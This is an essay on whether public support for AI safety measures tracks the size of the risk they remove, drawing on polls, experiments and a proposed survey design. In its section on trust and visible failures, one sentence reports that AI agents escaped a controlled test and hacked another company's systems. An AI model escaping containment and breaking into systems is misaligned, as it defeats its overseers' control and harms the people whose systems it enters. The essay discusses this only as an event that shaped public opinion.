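The first row assumes she values each measure by the expected number of lives it saves. Licensing would save 400 million lives on average and each of the other two measures 80 million, so she values them in the ratio 5:1:1. If she is fully insensitive to the size of the benefit, she would pay $10 for any measure that makes the world safer.

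Under Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, which give extra value to reducing a risk to zero, the launch ban is worth nearly four times as much as incident reporting, although both save the same expected number of lives. Licensing is still worth the most. But a person who ignored size and liked certainty would rank the launch ban first and have no preference between the other two.

In the last row, she thinks a risk deserves action only while it is above 5%, so she pays nothing for the ban. If she set the level at 9% instead, she would pay only $10 for licensing, because the fall from 9% to 5% would be worth nothing to her. Her answers about the two AI measures would then look just like insensitivity. Coleman and colleagues found required likelihoods of 20–30%, which are higher than all three risks, but those were for making prevention the highest priority, not for taking any action.

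If insensitivity best describes the public, weak and strong partial measures should win similar support when different people judge each one, and telling people how much risk a measure removes should change few minds. The surveys in which extinction ranked sixth of eight issues suggest that support for AI safety would also fall when people have to weigh it against healthcare or schools. That drop would not be evidence of insensitivity, because someone who calculated carefully might also withdraw her support after comparing it with those priorities.

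### Support for weak and strong measures

American pollsters have asked about many AI safety measures of differing strength. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. The AI Policy Institute had surveyed likely voters the week before. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a September 2025 survey of 2,000 adults on whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them. Researchers at the University of Maryland asked about government audits of AI programs already in use.

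| Measure | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety-test results | Verasight | 89% |
| Independent review before release | Verasight | 89% |
| Federal power to block a risky system | Verasight | 80% |
| Government audits, with problems fixed | University of Maryland | 78% |
| Proof of safety before release | Demand Progress | 76% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute | 71% |
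| Formal review before release | AI Policy Institute | 65% |
| Federal national-security testing | AI Policy Institute | 59% |

Support for safety measures does not rise with their strength. Publishing test results does not by itself stop a release, but it got 9 points more support than the power to block one. Requiring proof of safety, a standard that perhaps no company could meet, got only 5 points more than requiring tests.

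Much of the difference between the polls probably comes from their format. Verasight's four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100%, while 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents were unsure about mandatory testing. Among the Institute's respondents who gave an opinion, 85% were in favour, close to Verasight's figures for review and disclosure.

The AI Policy Institute also asked people whether they agreed with three statements about keeping AI under human control. It found that 86% agreed with requiring a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The 4-point gap is within the poll's margin of error, although the off switch would let companies carry on as they are until something went wrong, while the other rule might stop the leading laboratories for years.

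Insensitivity predicts these results, but they don't prove it. None of the questions gave a figure for the risk before or after the measure. Respondents may have thought that bad publicity would restrain companies more than a federal agency would, or they may have valued the stronger measure more but also disliked its cost more. People also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a statistical model of survey answers to estimate that legal requirements for AI are supported by 93.4% of people who think current rules are not strict enough and 72.9% of people who think they are already too strict.

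People distinguish much more sharply between measures when they see them together. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four options for the speed of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

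The wording of the AI Policy Institute's question makes it less certain that voters weigh safety against the benefits of AI and settle on a moderate measure. The standards option required guardrails that would prevent people from using AI to make bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control. A respondent who took this literally would think the standards removed the worst dangers with less sacrifice than a ban, and would have no reason to choose the ban. If the question had said that the standards would leave nine-tenths of the risk in place, more people might have chosen the ban.

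There is little sign that people place a strong premium on reducing a risk to zero. The off switch was "guaranteed", but it did only slightly better than the two statements without that word. The clearest evidence for a premium comes from a privacy experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), where people could bid for a label that guaranteed their personal data would not leak. On average, those who used the personalized AI service bid more than the label was worth, and the researchers suggest that the guarantee may be one reason. Across the whole sample, though, the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, so the overbidding may have come mostly from the kind of person who likes personalized services.

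The table does not include two much-discussed measures, incident reporting and placing outside evaluators inside laboratories. The closest question in these polls to the first is Verasight's on publishing test results, and the closest to the second is about who should do the testing.

### When people are told the risk

A few studies have put a number on the danger from AI. The closest to the three-measure comparison is a 2025 University of Queensland survey of 933 people in Australia. According to UQ News (2026), 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.

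Respondents were told the risk, the size of the cut and the length of the delay, and support seems to have fallen as the delay grew. But the published account gives only one size of cut. If ten years is the longest delay people would accept for a cut of 4.5 percentage points, and they reason in proportion, they should accept at most about one year for a cut of 0.45 points. If most Australians would also wait ten years for the smaller cut, they would be insensitive to its size. Until a survey asks about the smaller cut, the 80% support shows only that a large cut is popular.

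*New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that 94% of respondents to the same survey expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. The ten-year delay would leave a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, which is 150,000 times higher, yet most people supported the delay. They seem to treat the aviation standard as a goal rather than a threshold and to value progress towards it, which suggests that partial measures can win public support.

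About half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending human life by 20 years. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and the average person has 40 years left, a 1% risk shortens average life expectancy by 0.4 years, one-fiftieth of the 20 years gained. Anyone who believed the offer and counted only people alive today should take it. Those who refused may have given great weight to future generations or doubted that AI would deliver the benefits. Either way, they did not treat a 1% risk as too small to matter.

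Raising people's estimates of the risk has also been tried. The median estimate among Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience rose from 50% before the talk to 70% afterwards. The audience also came to give AI risk a higher priority, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that it should be a global priority. This is some evidence against the prediction that figures change few minds, but the talk argued for giving the risk priority as well as for a higher estimate, and there was no comparison group.

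Public opinion about the danger from AI has changed a lot since 2023, which allows a cruder check. In April of that year, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 51% would support a pause on some kinds of AI research, 25% would oppose one, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. More people expected AI to do good than harm, by 48% to 31%.

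By September 2026, the balance had reversed. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, compared with 46% in a 2023 YouGov poll with a similar question. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, has repeatedly asked groups of about 300 Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its latest survey. The organisation calls this a rough measure, but the trend agrees with the larger polls.

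If support for safety measures followed perceived danger, it should have risen as well. University of Maryland surveys that repeat the same questions show almost no change. Support for government audits was 77% in 2024 and 78% in the later survey, and support for testing before release barely moved from 81%. This fits the idea that opinion on safety measures hardly depends on probability, but the evidence is weak because support that starts near 80% has little room to grow.

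In another experiment, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working at a technology company whose largest AI model seemed to have subjective experience. Some read that the project had safeguards, some that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. Among the public, 48% supported the project with safeguards, 21% without them and 42% when the text didn't mention them. The difference between 48% and 42% is not statistically significant. People reacted strongly to reading that the project had no safeguards, but the experiment did not compare good safeguards with poor ones.

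No published experiment seems to have varied how much risk an AI safety measure removes. The central prediction, that the size of the reduction would make little difference to public support, is therefore untested.

### Safety against other goals

Polls that ask people to choose between AI safety and another goal almost always find a large majority for safety. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed progress, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In a Fox News poll that December, 8 in 10 registered voters wanted careful development, while 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults,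 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of the rest of the world first (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

Support for AI safety fell only slightly as Quinnipiac's questions made the competing goal more explicit. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, as Choi Won-jin (2026) reported for the South Korean news agency Newspim. Choi reported that 91% thought it important to have guardrails for AI, 86% favoured independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 81% put safety ahead of innovation.

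These questions hardly test the prediction that support would fall, although the results seem to contradict it. Slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly, and most respondents already wanted it to slow down. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

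The October poll also asked how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 people rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Around half gave promoting innovation one of those ratings, and slightly fewer gave one to competing with China. Since people rated each goal separately, the answers don't show whether they would accept more risk of losing control of AI to save jobs.

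None of these choices include healthcare or education, the issues that outranked extinction in the work by Coleman and colleagues. An older survey hints at what might happen if they did. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports that, among people who disagreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, 36% explained that other problems were more important, and many mentioned climate change. But only about a quarter of the public disagreed, and concern about AI has risen since. A poll that asked Americans to choose between $10 billion for AI safety and $10 billion for hospitals would be a much harder test of support for AI safety than any question about China.

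### Trust, fairness and visible failures

People might also support AI safety measures for reasons that have little to do with the probability of a catastrophe. They may not trust the companies, they may think it unfair that a few firms profit from a technology that puts everyone at risk, or they may have seen AI systems go wrong. If so, a voter who gives the same support to a 1-point and a 5-point cut in risk is expressing a view about who should be in control rather than making an error about numbers.

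In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Support for the same test therefore varied by 35 points depending on who would run it, which is more than the difference between any two measures in the table above.

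People also care whether a measure is compulsory. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In a poll of Republican voters for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 71% wanted mandatory testing, 17% wanted companies to test voluntarily and 12% wanted no testing before release (The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026)). Mandatory testing probably lowers the risk more than voluntary testing, so people may prefer it because it is more effective as well as because they distrust companies.

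People can distrust companies without knowing whom to trust instead. When Verasight asked whether the government or the AI company Anthropic was better placed to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. The December 2025 Fox News poll also found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

Gallup found 80% support for AI safety rules in 2025, before the incidents of 2026. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and in September a researcher at Anthropic resigned over the danger to humanity. Between August and September, the share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, too small a change to be sure it is real. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good in daily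 life were nearly the same in September as in March. The incidents may have strengthened people's views or made them more likely to vote on the issue, but they did not create the support.

Fairness is the hardest of these explanations to check because none of the polls measured it directly, though the concern for workers is consistent with it. An experiment described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could help separate some of the motives. Participants choose between two proposed regulations that differ in their purpose (safety or innovation), who writes them (for example, government authorities or technology firms) and whether they apply nationally or internationally. If people prefer rules written by government even when the purpose is innovation, distrust of companies matters independently of safety. But the proposals don't differ in how much they would reduce risk, so the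 experiment can't show whether a larger reduction would add support.

Trust and insensitivity to the size of a risk reduction may both affect people's judgements. A person who distrusts a company may disbelieve, and so ignore, any figure for its safety programme. Someone who finds a 5-point cut in risk hard to evaluate may rely on something easier to judge, such as whether she trusts the inspector.

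### How flat support could help and harm

If people give weak and strong measures similar support, a government doesn't need an ambitious plan to win public approval. It could start with incident reporting, which is cheap and gives few people a reason to object. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would be worth $100,000 to each American, so passing a modest measure could do far more good than proposing a strong one that the legislature rejects.

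The public may be satisfied too easily. Voters who can't tell a rule that halves the risk from one that removes a tenth of it won't punish a legislator who chooses the weaker rule. Companies would then have an incentive to offer whichever measure looks most like action and costs them least.

Responses to the AI Policy Institute's questions about data centres suggest how this might happen. When the choice was between banning data centres locally and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and transparency rules, 38% did. The 19-point drop may partly reflect people who reasonably judged that the rules would deal with their concerns. But the question gave no evidence that the rules would work, and a promise of ineffective rules might have reduced support for the ban just as much.

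Distrust limits this to some extent. According to Choi, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on 29 September 2026 to self-regulation in place of legal rules. The preference for required review suggests that many voters would regard a voluntary agreement as too weak. But voters can tell whether a rule is compulsory much more easily than whether it works. A mandatory audit that checks the wrong things looks the same to the public as one that catches dangerous systems, and polls would use the same name for both.

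It is unclear whether satisfaction with weak measures would last. An accident could show that a rule is ineffective and renew demand for a better one. But if the rule was meant to prevent extinction, that accident might itself cause extinction.

### A survey that would settle the matter

A survey could separate these explanations by describing the same measure to everyone and changing only the figures. Respondents would read that every new AI model must pass a safety test before release, and that a panel of experts has estimated the risk of extinction this century with and without the test. Each person would see one of four estimates at random:

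- a fall from 10% to 9%
- a fall from 10% to 5%
- a fall from 1% to zero
- a fall from 2% to 1%

Researchers would show the change in risk on a sheet of 1,000 dots, because dots helped people in the airbag survey judge the size of a risk reduction. They would tell respondents that the estimates were hypothetical and ask them to vote as if the estimates were true.

The fall from 2% to 1% is meant to identify people who value a measure by the proportion of the risk it removes. They would value it as highly as the fall from 10% to 5%, because both halve the risk. Someone who paid in proportion to lives saved would pay a fifth as much for it, and someone who ignored risks below 5% would pay nothing.

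Half of the respondents would vote on paying for the tests with a one-off tax of $20 per household, and the other half on taking the same sum from the health budget. Researchers would also vary whether a government agency, independent experts or the companies themselves run the tests.

Results for the four estimates would differ greatly depending on which rule people follow. Suppose people pay in proportion to the cut in risk, with a median payment of $10 for the fall from 10% to 9% and $50 for the fall to 5%, and payments vary as widely as they did in the bird study. Then about 32% of the first group and 73% of the second would vote for the $20 tax. If people ignore the size of the cut, about 32% of each group would vote for it. With 2,400 respondents, or 600 for each estimate, the survey could detect a difference in support of about 8 points, so finding no difference would mean that any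 effect of the figures was small.

If the two groups voted the same way, there would still be two possible explanations, so the survey should also ask respondents how much they believe the tests would reduce the risk. If the groups believe in cuts of very different sizes and still vote the same way, people are insensitive to the size of the reduction. If both groups believe in roughly the same cut, whatever the panel said, they have replaced the stated figures with their own, and the result would be better evidence about the credibility of experts than about the value people place on safety. Votes that differ by who runs the tests but not by the figures would support the explanation based on trust, especially if people believed the tests worked equally well whoever ran them.

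A final question would test whether weak measures make people complacent. After voting, half of the respondents would learn that the testing programme had been adopted, and the other half that it had been rejected. All of them would then vote on a licensing system that would halve the remaining risk. Licensing would remove 2.5 percentage points if the tests had cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and 4.5 points if they had cut it only to 9%. People who keep track of the remaining risk should therefore lose more interest in licensing after the strong programme is adopted than after the weak one is. If interest falls by the same amount in both groups, adopting a weak measure would reduce support for stronger ones as much as adopting an effective measure would.
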